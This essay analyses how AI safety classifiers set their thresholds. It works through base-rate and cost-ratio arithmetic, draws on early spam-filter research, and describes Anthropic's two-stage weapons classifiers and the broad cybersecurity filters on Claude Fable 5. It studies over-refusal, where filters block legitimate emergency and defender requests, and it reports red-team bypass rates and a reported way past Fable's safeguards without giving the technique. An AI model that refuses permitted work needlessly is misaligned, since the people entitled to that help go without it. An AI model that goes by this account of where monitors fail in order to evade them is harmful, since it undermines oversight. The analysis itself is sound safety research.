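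Precision also depends on the share of requests that are harmful, so precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in a product. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) tested a medical safety classifier built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 464 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. It missed 0.86% of the harmful prompts and flagged 16% of the harmless ones, so about 97% of its flags were correct. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would make only 0.6% of its flags correct. The paper infers that a deployed system would flag one legitimate query in six. That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary patients, because the harmless prompts came from XSTest, where they were deliberately written to look unsafe. For emergencies that look like abuse, 16% may be closer to the true rate. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) also warns that excessive false positives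 are especially troublesome because most real use of language models is benign.

### One emergency for every hundred abusers

Ordinary requests have dominated the calculations so far. This one counts only emergencies and abuse, and assumes that their content is indistinguishable, as when the hospital technician and the criminal send the same script. With 10 emergencies and 1,000 abusive requests, the odds that a request is an emergency are 1:100, so any decision the filter makes about the technician's request also applies to 100 abusive ones.

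If the system refuses all 101, it fails one person in an emergency. If it helps them all, it helps 100 abusers. Full help is therefore justified on content alone only when

cost of failing one emergency > 100 × cost of helping one abuser.

In the worked example, where each missed case of abuse does 100 units of harm, a blocked emergency would have to do more than 10,000 for helping to be the better choice. If the two did equal harm, refusing would prevent 100 times as much harm as it caused. The calculation can therefore favour blocking even when everyone involved knows that some of the people refused are in real trouble. Including harmless, non-urgent users who send similar text, such as students taking apart old malware, makes helping look somewhat better. But if blocking each student does 1 unit of harm, it would take about 10,000 such students for every 100 abusers to balance the harm.

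The right choice could change, most obviously, with the harm each mistake causes, counting only harm that the other choice would have prevented. Suppose one answered abusive request in 1,000 leads to a death that a refusal would have prevented, and one refused emergency in five leads to a death that an answer would have prevented. Refusing an emergency is then 200 times as harmful as answering an abusive request, and the system should help. If most people in those emergencies would have phoned a poison centre anyway, so that only one refusal in 100 leads to such a death, the ratio falls to 10 and the system should refuse.

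The odds can also vary widely by topic. Suppose three of the ten emergencies concern a child who has swallowed medicine, and only six of the 1,000 abusive requests ask about the same thing. For those requests the odds are 1:2, and helping is right if failing a parent is more than twice as bad as helping a poisoner. For all other requests, the odds worsen to 1:142. These numbers are invented, but frightened parents probably outnumber poisoners by more than incident responders outnumber hackers, and a single ratio for all traffic would hide that difference.

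The filter's score is less useful here. A score at the threshold of 2.27 lowers the break-even ratio from 100 to about 79, and a score of 5 raises it to about 308. Evidence from outside the content could change the ratio much more. If a genuine responder were 100 times as likely as an attacker to produce that evidence, the odds would become even, and the system should then help whenever failing an emergency is a worse mistake than helping an attacker. A partial answer that is more useful to the responder than to the attacker would instead change how harmful each mistake is.

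### When nobody knows the base rate

These results depend on the figures of 1,000 and 10, which are assumptions. Axelsson likewise called his own probabilities "subjective at present". Base rates also differ between products. With the threshold kept at 2.27, the example filter's precision is about 40% if one request in 100 is abusive and 0.07% if one in 100,000 is. A tool sold only to security teams might receive one emergency for every three abusive requests, while a free chatbot might receive one for every 500.

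They can also differ from one week to the next. On 21 October 2026, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in the programming language PHP, according to *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal. Many administrators had an urgent reason that week to ask how to exploit one of those flaws, so the question presumably meant something different than usual.

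This is a good objection to any exact threshold, but a rough range can still settle many cases. If a provider believes there are between 10 and 1,000 abusers for every real emergency, it should refuse when failing someone in an emergency is less than 10 times as bad as helping an abuser, and help when it is more than 1,000 times as bad. The provider needs a better estimate only when the harm ratio falls between those limits.

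The provider can't easily get that estimate from its flag rate, the share of all traffic that the filter stops. If abuse in the example doubled, the number of stopped requests would rise by only 6%, from about 12,450 to 13,200. A popular new course in computer security could cause the same rise. If emergencies doubled, the filter would stop six more requests per million.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

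Estimates of how common attacks were changed quickly in late 2026. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The statements don't measure quite the same thing, and the NCSC stressed that attackers were using old weaknesses, not the newly found ones. Even so, a provider that set its thresholds by the official picture in early November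 would have been relying on outdated information.

More attacks mean more abusive requests, but they also mean more victims with malware to analyse. What matters for the break-even ratio is which grows faster:

new odds = old odds × (growth in emergencies ÷ growth in abuse).

The table applies this to three hypothetical cases. It also shows the threshold recalculated for the new amount of abuse, with missed abuse still counted as 100 times as bad as a false block.

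| Case | Emergencies per million | Abuse per million | Odds | New threshold | Emergencies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 10 | 1,000 | 1:100 | 2.27 | 59% (6) |
| Both double | 20 | 2,000 | 1:100 | 2.04 | 68% (14) |
| Emergencies double, abuse rises by a fifth | 20 | 1,200 | 1:60 | 2.21 | 62% (12) |
| Abuse triples, emergencies stay level | 10 | 3,000 | 1:300 | 1.90 | 73% (7) |

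The evidence that genuine emergencies rose is fairly strong. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported sharp increases in October, many of them between 30% and 100%. The cloud-security company Wiz received three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June, and victims who can't hire a response team have more reason to try an AI system. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents over the previous October, and Rapid7's total rose by 41% while its severe incidents stayed level. Severe incidents are the most likely to produce emergency requests, so if Rapid7's experience is typical, emergencies grew much less than total incidents did.

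It is harder to say how much more abuse reached the filters of commercial AI systems. The NCSC, quoted in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), said attackers combined hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Requests to an open model on the attacker's own machine never pass through a provider's filter, but requests sent through a reseller may well do so. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that dozens of groups were handing more decisions to AI agents, and that older open models with weak safeguards worked well enough for many of those groups (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Abuse of hosted models therefore probably grew more slowly than attacks did. However, an agent that tries every possible way in can send thousands of requests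 in one attack, so the number of abusive requests may have grown faster than the number of attackers.

The NCSC's Dave Chismon warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could, so a doubling of breaches need not double the emergency requests that a provider receives. A modest shift of the odds towards emergencies looks somewhat more likely than a shift away from them, but only the providers have the data to check. Even after such a shift, at odds of 1:60, failing someone in an emergency would have to be 60 times as bad as helping an abuser before the content of a request alone justified full help.

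In all three cases, abuse becomes a larger share of traffic, so the cost-weighted rule lowers the threshold and the filter blocks a larger share of emergencies. When abuse and emergencies both double, the ratio between them stays the same, but blocked emergencies rise from 6 to 14 per million requests. Six of the eight extra blocks come from the doubling, and the other two come from the lower threshold. A provider that kept its threshold at 2.27 would block 12 emergencies instead of 14, but it would let through 464 abusive requests instead of about 335.

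## What spam filtering learned about losing legitimate mail

Designers of email filters have worked on this trade-off since the 1990s, though in email, losing a legitimate message is usually worse than letting spam through, the reverse of the worked example. An extra advertisement wastes a few seconds, while a lost job offer may matter for years. Early researchers assigned a number to how much worse it was to lose a legitimate message, and found that the same filter could be clearly useful or worse than no filter, depending on the number they chose.

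### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

The early research filters were mostly naive Bayes classifiers, which learn from mail that somebody has already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. The filter picks out the words that best separate the two piles, often a few hundred of them, and counts how often each appears in each pile. For a new message, it starts from the overall odds of spam and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each word:

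odds of spam = (spam share / legitimate share) × (P(word 1 | spam) / P(word 1 | legitimate)) × (P(word 2 | spam) / P(word 2 | legitimate)) × …

Suppose one message in six is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1:5. If "free" is 10 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail and "adult" is 25 times as common, a message containing both has odds of 50:1, a probability of 98%. If it also contains "syntax", which is 50 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, the odds fall to 1:1. This example ignores the ratios contributed by listed words that don't appear in the message.

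The method is naive because it treats every word as separate evidence. Spam that contains "click" usually contains "here" as well, so the second word adds little, but the filter counts it in full. Over many words this pushes most scores close to 0 or 1. Graham's *A Plan for Spam*, an essay that inspired several open-source filters, treated anything above 0.9 as spam and noted that the exact threshold hardly mattered, because few messages scored in the middle. But a legitimate message can also score very close to 1, and then moving the threshold won't stop the filter from blocking it.

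Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, set the threshold at 99.9%, because they considered losing a legitimate message far worse than reading a junk one. They doubted that the classifier's probabilities were accurate, but after looking at the values they thought 99.9% was reasonable. In a test on 251 messages, their percentages imply that the filter blocked five of 76 legitimate messages when it used words alone, and four when it also used 35 hand-picked phrases. They then added about 20 other features, including the sender's type of internet domain, the time of day and whether the user's mail program recognised the sender. With these the filter blocked no legitimate mail, and it caught 98.3% of the junk instead of 94.3%. (Blocking none of 76 is still compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.)

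Sahami and colleagues also ran a filter on everything one user received in a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked three of 177 legitimate ones. Two were news stories about "hype" among search engines. In the third, someone had written "Check out this spam..." and pasted in a complete junk message, much as an incident responder pastes an attack log under a line of explanation. The researchers concluded that the user would have lost nothing significant and that the filter was practical for commercial use. One week of one person's mail is weak evidence for that. Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* (2006), calculated that the true rate of false blocks could have been from 0.3% to 4.9%.

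### Putting a price on a lost message

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, used the symbol λ (lambda) for the difference in cost. Blocking one legitimate message is as bad as letting λ spam messages through. The cost-weighted rule then says to block a message when its probability of being spam is above

t = λ / (1 + λ).

A λ of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a λ of 9 gives 0.9, and a λ of 999 gives the 0.999 that Sahami and colleagues used. To compare a filter with having no filter at all, they defined the total cost ratio:

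total cost ratio = N_spam / (λ × legitimate messages blocked + spam passed).

The ratio divides the cost of having no filter, when the user deletes every spam message by hand, by the cost of the filter's mistakes. If the ratio is below 1, the user would be better off without the filter.

They tested their filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list mixed with 481 spam messages that one of them had received. The table shows their best results at each λ, and its last row shows a version with different settings.

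| λ | Threshold | What happens to blocked mail | Spam caught | Legitimate messages blocked | Total cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Goes back to the sender, whose effort doesn't count | 83% | 2 | 5.66 |
| 9 | 0.9 | Goes back to the sender, whose effort counts | 78% | 2 | 3.94 |
| 999 | 0.999 | Deleted | 63% | 0 | 2.86 |
| 999 (other settings) | 0.999 | Deleted | 74% | 2 | 0.23 |

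In the second row, the filter blocked two legitimate messages and let 104 spam messages through. At λ = 9 the ratio is 481 / (9 × 2 + 104) = 481/122, or 3.94, so the filter cuts the user's burden by about three-quarters. If the system deletes blocked mail and λ is 999, the same mistakes give 481 / (999 × 2 + 104) = 481/2,102, or 0.23, so using the filter is more than four times the burden of deleting all the spam by hand.

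Raising the threshold didn't reduce the number of legitimate messages blocked here. With the settings in the last row and a threshold of 0.9, the filter caught 370 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. At 0.999, it caught only 355 and still blocked two. Those two messages evidently scored above 99.9%, like the spam it caught.

At λ = 999, even a filter that caught all 481 spam messages would have a ratio of only 481/999, or 0.48, if it blocked a single legitimate message. Androutsopoulos and colleagues got a ratio above 1 only when the filter used exactly 300 words and reduced each word to its base form. Even then, the ratio ended up above 1 only when they used all the training mail. They doubted that anyone could find such settings in practice, and concluded that the filter was not safe enough to use if blocked mail was deleted.

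Their test was also too small to show that the successful version was safe. That version caught about 300 spam messages, so at λ = 999 it is worth having only if it blocks fewer than about one legitimate message in 8,000. To be 95% sure of meeting that limit, they would have needed to test about 24,000 legitimate messages with none blocked, but they had only 2,412. The usual percentages don't show these problems. Weighted accuracy counts each legitimate message 999 times, and the version with a ratio of 0.23 scored 99.912%, while having no filter scored 99.980%.

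### Deleting, bouncing and filing

The three values of λ reflected different ways a mail system might handle a blocked message. Deletion gets 999 because the message is lost and neither the sender nor the recipient knows. For the lower values, Androutsopoulos and colleagues imagined a system that returns the message and asks the sender to send it again to a private, unfiltered address. The request would include a riddle, such as naming the capital of France, to keep out automated spam. A false block then takes a minute of the sender's time, which they treated as equal to letting through nine spam messages, or one if the recipient doesn't care about the sender's time. A second paper from the group, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, adds a system that only marks suspected spam and leaves it in the mailbox, which also justifies a lower λ.

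Most people today have a spam folder, and the harm of misfiling a legitimate message there depends on whether they look in it. Cormack and Lynam make the expected harm of a false block depend on how likely it is, how likely the user is to retrieve the message, and how much the message matters. Suppose deleting a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as letting a spam message through (λ = 999). If users find nine in ten misfiled messages in time, λ falls to about 100, ignoring the effort of searching, and the filter should treat a message as spam only when the probability that it is spam exceeds about 0.99. If they never look, the folder is no better than deletion. Cormack's 2008 review of the field, *Email Spam Filtering*, describes the folder as one that people read irregularly or never.

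A spam folder gives the least protection to mail that is both urgent and unexpected. Someone who has bought a plane ticket will notice that the receipt hasn't come and look for it. Cormack's example of the opposite case is a message from one's spouse to "come home right away". The recipient isn't expecting it and has no reason to search, and it may be useless by the time it turns up.

Nobody has measured λ, the weight given to losing a legitimate message relative to letting spam through. Cormack and Lynam quote Hidalgo's objection that no evidence supports setting it at either 9 or 999. They preferred to report the two error rates separately and let readers apply their own weights. Their *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, which describes a large public comparison of filters, compares the two rates to a car's fuel consumption and its deaths per kilometre, which nobody would add together. Reporting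 the rates separately is sensible, but whoever sets a filter's threshold still has to trade one error against the other.

A second problem with the total cost ratio is that it assumes people without a filter lose no mail. The man whose mail Cormack and Lynam studied, known as X, started using a filter after he overlooked two important messages among bursts of spam. Cormack also cites a researcher who carefully sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and disagreed with himself on three of them, or 0.16%. The best filter on X's mail wrongly blocked 0.07%. At rates like these, a filter may reduce how much mail a person misses overall, and a λ of 999 on its own would not reflect that.

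### Which messages filters block

Cormack and Lynam ran 11 versions of six filters on the 49,086 messages that X received over eight months, of which 9,038 were legitimate, and sorted the false blocks by type. Personal messages made up about 51% of his legitimate mail, while receipts, itineraries, passwords and other messages from online transactions made up about 4%. Without the two weakest filters, there were 115 false blocks, counting a message once for each filter that blocked it. Personal messages made up 22 of these (19%) and transaction messages 29 (25%), so a transaction message was roughly 17 times as likely to be blocked as a personal one. Advertising that X had agreed to receive made up close to 0% of his legitimate mail but 15% of the false blocks.

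Cormack and Lynam concluded that filters tend to lose less important mail. The best filters blocked none of about 4,600 personal messages, but "personal" included everyone X already corresponded with. First messages from strangers made up about 1% of his legitimate mail, or some 90 messages. The weakest filter, CRM114, blocked 15 of them, or about one in six, compared with 3.3% of his legitimate mail overall. The one-in-six figure is rough because the 1% comes from a sample of 352 messages. Several better filters blocked no first messages from strangers. These messages are the closest thing in email to an emergency request, because the filter has no history with the sender to weigh against the content.

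The TREC comparison tested 53 filters, 44 of them from twelve research groups, on several collections of mail. The table shows two of the filters, ijsSPAM2 from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia and the open-source Bogofilter. The Enron collection contains mail from the company's employees, and each of the other collections contains one person's mail.

| Mail collection | ijsSPAM2: legitimate blocked | ijsSPAM2: spam passed | Bogofilter: legitimate blocked | Bogofilter: spam passed |
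|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 0.23% | 0.95% | 0.01% | 10.47% |
| X | 1.52% | 0.34% | 0.08% | 6.51% |
| S. B. | 0.16% | 11.74% | 0.00% | 73.03% |
| T. M. | 0.36% | 3.43% | 0.11% | 18.41% |

With the same software, X would have lost nearly ten times as large a share of his legitimate mail as S. B. Which filter is better also depends on λ. On S. B.'s mail, ijsSPAM2 blocked 10 legitimate messages and passed 91 of 775 spam messages, for a total cost ratio of 4.3 at λ = 9 and 0.08 at λ = 999. Bogofilter blocked no legitimate messages and passed 566 spam messages, for a ratio of 1.4 at both values of λ.

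Cormack and Lynam also broke down S. B.'s false blocks by type. Seven of the ten that ijsSPAM2 made were automated or commercial messages and none were personal, which fits the reassuring conclusion, but the results for weaker filters don't. Of the 210 legitimate messages that one filter from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications blocked, 121 came from people who wrote to S. B. often. Another filter from the same group blocked 131 encrypted messages, while the group's other three blocked one encrypted message each. Its overall false-block rate was 5.7%, compared with about 3% for the others. Encrypted mail accounted for most of that difference, which a reader could not have learned from the overall rate alone.

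### What vendors publish

Virus Bulletin's *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (2005) dismissed the phrase "99% accurate" as almost meaningless. Cormack and Lynam's data show that a filter can become more accurate while blocking far more legitimate mail. On X's mail, the filter SpamAssassin made 611 mistakes in its main configuration, and only six of them were legitimate messages blocked as spam. When the researchers moved its threshold to make accuracy as high as possible, total mistakes fell to about 340 and accuracy rose from 98.8% to 99.3%. But the filter then blocked about 146 legitimate messages, 24 times as many as before.

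A published false-block rate can mislead if it divides by the wrong total. Cormack found that a magazine's test of 41 commercial filters divided the number of blocked legitimate messages by all mail, including spam. Only 2,386 of the 10,413 messages were legitimate, so every rate came out at about a quarter of its true value. His corrected rates for ten of the products range from 0.12% to 1.05%. The testers had also thrown out about 600 messages, some because they couldn't agree on whether the messages were spam, which removed some of the cases where a filter was most likely to go wrong.

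Large email providers today mostly advertise how much spam they catch. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts (*Gmail's protections are strong and effective*, 2025). Its undated product page, *Email that keeps your private information safe*, gives the same percentage for spam, phishing and malware together, and a volume of nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. A filter that blocked every message would score 100% on this measure. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*. If each user received ten legitimate messages a day and Gmail misfiled one in 1,000, 25 million legitimate messages a day would land in the wrong folder without changing the advertised 99.9%.

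### How far the comparison with AI filters goes

The formula for λ applies to AI filters, but the values from spam research don't. One spam message does little harm, and Cormack estimates that a spammer can make a profit if one recipient in ten thousand responds. One answer from an AI system could help somebody break into a hospital. With the figures in the worked example, λ is 0.01 and the threshold is about 1%, compared with the 99.9% that Sahami and colleagues used. Email viruses and phishing are closer to the AI case, and Cormack treats them as possible exceptions to the rule that missed spam matters less than lost legitimate mail.

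Spam is also probably far more common than abuse of AI systems. It made up 82% of X's mail, so when SpamAssassin blocked one of his messages, it was right more than 99.9% of the time. An AI filter with the same error rates would be right less often when it blocked something.

Spam filters improve because the same senders write again and users correct mistakes. Cormack and Lynam estimated that the share of legitimate mail wrongly blocked by one filter, SpamProbe, fell from 0.96% to 0.05% over eight months of one user's mail, with the user's corrections fed back after every message. They suggest that filters quickly learn what each shop or newsletter sends. A person in an emergency may write to an AI system only once, from a new account, and never report the refusal, so the provider can't learn much from the mistake.

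The largest difference between misfiling a message and refusing a request is in what the user can recover. A misfiled message still exists and the user can find it a week later, but a refusal leaves no answer to find. However, a user who gets a visible refusal knows about it at once, while the recipient of a misfiled message usually doesn't know it was misfiled. In this respect a refusal is more like a bounced message than a deleted one. Androutsopoulos and colleagues could give bouncing a λ of only 9 because their bounce included a second address that worked. A refusal does as little harm only if it leads to help that arrives in time, such as a poison centre's phone number or a partial answer.

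Their riddle wouldn't be enough to protect such a route in an AI system. It works against spam because a spammer sends millions of messages and can't answer a question for each one, but an attacker who needs only one response from the AI can easily name the capital of France.

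## How deployed AI filters choose their thresholds

Androutsopoulos and colleagues published the cost ratio, λ, behind each of their spam thresholds, so a reader who disagreed with it could recalculate the threshold. Anthropic has described its filters in more detail than most AI companies, but it sets thresholds without stating a cost ratio. In its research on weapons filters, it fixed the share of ordinary chats that a classifier may refuse. For the cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5, it chose to block a wide range of requests it believed were probably harmless.

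### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues described the first version in 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute.

The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the model may help with. For example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and the developers train the classifier on them. Synthetic data suits rare events because a company can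 generate a thousand questions from hospitals treating nerve-agent victims without ever having received one. However, an emergency that nobody wrote into the rules will appear in the training data only by chance.

The newer system works in two stages. A very cheap check called a linear probe runs on all traffic. As Claude writes, each token (a word or part of a word) produces a long list of internal values, called activations. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results:

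z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A single flag cuts off the rest of an answer. To keep one alarming word from triggering a flag, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens during training, and the deployed system keeps a running average. Training also penalises confident mistakes on harmless text especially heavily. These measures should protect a student who mentions a nerve agent once, but they probably do much less for a toxicologist whose whole document is about one.

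If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier scores the question and the answer together, and the final score combines both stages:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe scores an exchange at 4 (strongly harmful) and the classifier scores it at −3 (fairly harmless), the combined score is 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85, which is still on the harmful side of zero. A high probe score can therefore outweigh the score from the stronger classifier.

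In a trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million requests, that means the second stage received about 55,000 and flagged 500, or about one in 110. A first stage that uses little computing can be oversensitive because its false alarms use some extra computing but don't block an answer. In an earlier two-stage version, the researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks and applied the limit on refusals to the second stage.

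### Setting a threshold on ordinary chats

That limit came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of these chats. This means scoring the chats, sorting them by score, and setting the threshold just below the top one in a thousand.

The Neyman-Pearson approach can set a filter's threshold by limiting the share of ordinary requests it may block. In the worked example, where d' is 3, a 0.1% limit puts the threshold at 3.09. The filter then stops 46% of abuse and blocks 28% of emergencies. This threshold would be the best choice only if missing a case of abuse were 8.5 times as bad as a false block, and that ratio is far too low when the abuse is getting help with a chemical weapon.

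The real classifiers separate the two groups much better than that. Cunningham and colleagues tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. With the best probe, about 1.4% of these exchanges produced a harmful answer that the probe hadn't flagged. If the probe had caught all the others, its d' would be about 5.3. (The true value is probably lower, because some attempts must have failed without the probe's help.) At a d' of 5.3, the same 0.1% limit makes sense only if missing an abusive request is about 94 times as bad as a false block when one request in 1,000 is abusive, or about 9,400 times as bad when one in 100,000 is. So a developer who picks 0.1% because it sounds low is also setting this ratio, and can't know its value without an estimate of how common abuse is.

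Emergencies are too rare to affect this threshold, so a classifier could meet the 0.1% limit and still block nearly all of them.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe and the Haiku classifier each refused 0.1% of WildChat. The probe stopped attacks almost as well as the classifier but flagged benign scientific requests more often. They give no figure for this difference, so it could be small. It is still direct evidence that two filters with the same average refusal rate can treat an unusual group of legitimate users differently. The probe now supplies slightly more than half of the final score.

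### What the production figures measure

Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2025 system refused 0.38% of production traffic. The 0.05% refusal rate they give for their new system comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real requests but its decisions didn't affect users.

Anthropic's summary describes both figures as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines its figure as the proportion of queries refused, which includes correct blocks. Calculating the false-block rate would require knowing which of the 500 flagged requests per million were legitimate. The rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 500 came from would-be weapons makers, to 0.05%, if none did.

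The average false-block rate therefore can't exceed the flag rate, which is reassuring for ordinary users. But the flag rate is very little evidence of how the filter treats emergencies, because if it blocked all ten emergencies in a million requests, they would account for only ten of the 500 flags. The shadow deployment also withheld no answers, so users had no lost answers to complain about.

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates what the new design achieved. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older system, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The table compares that version with the three systems they developed later.

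| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system refused more requests than the two before it, about 140 more per million than the two-stage version. Its improvement in resisting attacks is less certain than the table suggests. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the two-stage version. If the two systems were equally strong, testers would find 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none nearly half the time. The saving in computing is much clearer, at about seven-eighths. A filter that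 needs less computing is easier to run on every request, but that saving may have led to a few more refusals.

### OpenAI's and Google's designs

OpenAI's biology safeguards also have two stages, but the first sorts by subject. According to OpenAI's description, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, a fast "topical classifier" determines whether the content relates to biology, and if it does, a second check that takes more compute follows. The topic is easy to judge but reveals almost nothing about purpose. Vaccine researchers and weapons makers both pass to the second stage, which has to distinguish them almost entirely on its own.

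Google lets developers who build on its Gemini models make part of the decision. In 2025, its documentation for the Gemini API listed four adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For each category, the filter rated the probability that a text was unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer chose the level at which to block it. Some protections, such as those for child safety, were fixed. Google warned that the filter acted on the probability of harm, not its severity. The cost-weighted rule requires both, so the developer has to account for severity when choosing a level. A hospital's software team can therefore loosen the filter in advance, but a person using someone else's app in an emergency can't change it.

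### Fable 5 and the wider safety margin

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, and the two differ mostly in their filters. At launch, Anthropic described Fable's classifiers as a wider-coverage extension of its earlier ones.

Anthropic chose the thresholds for its cybersecurity classifiers by first limiting missed abuse. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the worked example, the most similar rule is to miss at most 5% of abuse, and that rule blocked 87% of emergencies.

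Anthropic chose a broad filter partly because it considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Attackers who can make money from that ability will keep trying to get past a filter, and no classifier stops every attempt. If the filter starts blocking well short of the dangerous requests, someone who gets slightly past that line obtains only an answer that was probably harmless. Anthropic also wanted to release the model soon, and a broad filter let programmers, analysts and everyone else use it while work on the filter continued. The fallback to Opus 4.8 was meant to reduce the disruption for people whose requests were blocked. If the fallback answers well enough, each false block is less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold under the cost-weighted rule.

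The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate per request is lower because a session can contain many requests. If every session had ten requests, each equally likely to trigger the filter, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests, which is a flag rate like the 0.05%.

The rate was much higher for some kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on how the safeguards disrupted independent tests, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A drop that large suggests that many questions got no answer at all, since Opus 4.8 could have answered a good share of them. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable handled itself, 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple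 weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

Some of the early blocks were plainly mistakes. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that its writer asked "What is protein?" on the day after the launch and was downgraded to Opus. Anthropic soon fixed that mistake. Late the same day, after an outcry, it also announced that it would stop silently weakening answers about building frontier models and would instead switch those requests to Opus with a notice.

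Security professionals objected at once. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team, who found that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo complained that asking for secure code led to a downgrade, and he suspected that the filter reacted to keywords. Anthropic describes its classifiers as trained AI systems, not word lists, though a trained system with a very low threshold could behave similarly. According to AIChief's summary of the remarks, Suiche also called the strictness understandable so early on and expected it to ease.

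### The July classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic disagreed with the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, and pointed out that many users had found the safeguards too broad rather than too weak.

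Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not report the size of that increase.

Anthropic's own testing suggests that this change prevented too little harm to justify it. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in the Amazon report, and every model tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. Blocking an answer that an attacker can get elsewhere prevents almost no harm. But Anthropic had just lost the use of its two newest models for nearly three weeks. Missed abuse can lead a government to act against the provider, while a defender losing an afternoon of work has very little effect on the provider.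 A threshold that is sensible for the company may therefore be too strict for society as a whole.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, made the fullest case against the July classifier in the company's essay *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for reporting and handling software vulnerabilities. She argues that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, so a filter that interrupts this work slows down the people it should protect. She adds that attackers can turn to open-weight or foreign models, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She compares the situation to the 1990s, when US export rules on encryption led to browsers with weak ciphers that criminals could break. She asks to remove only the guardrails most likely to stop defenders.

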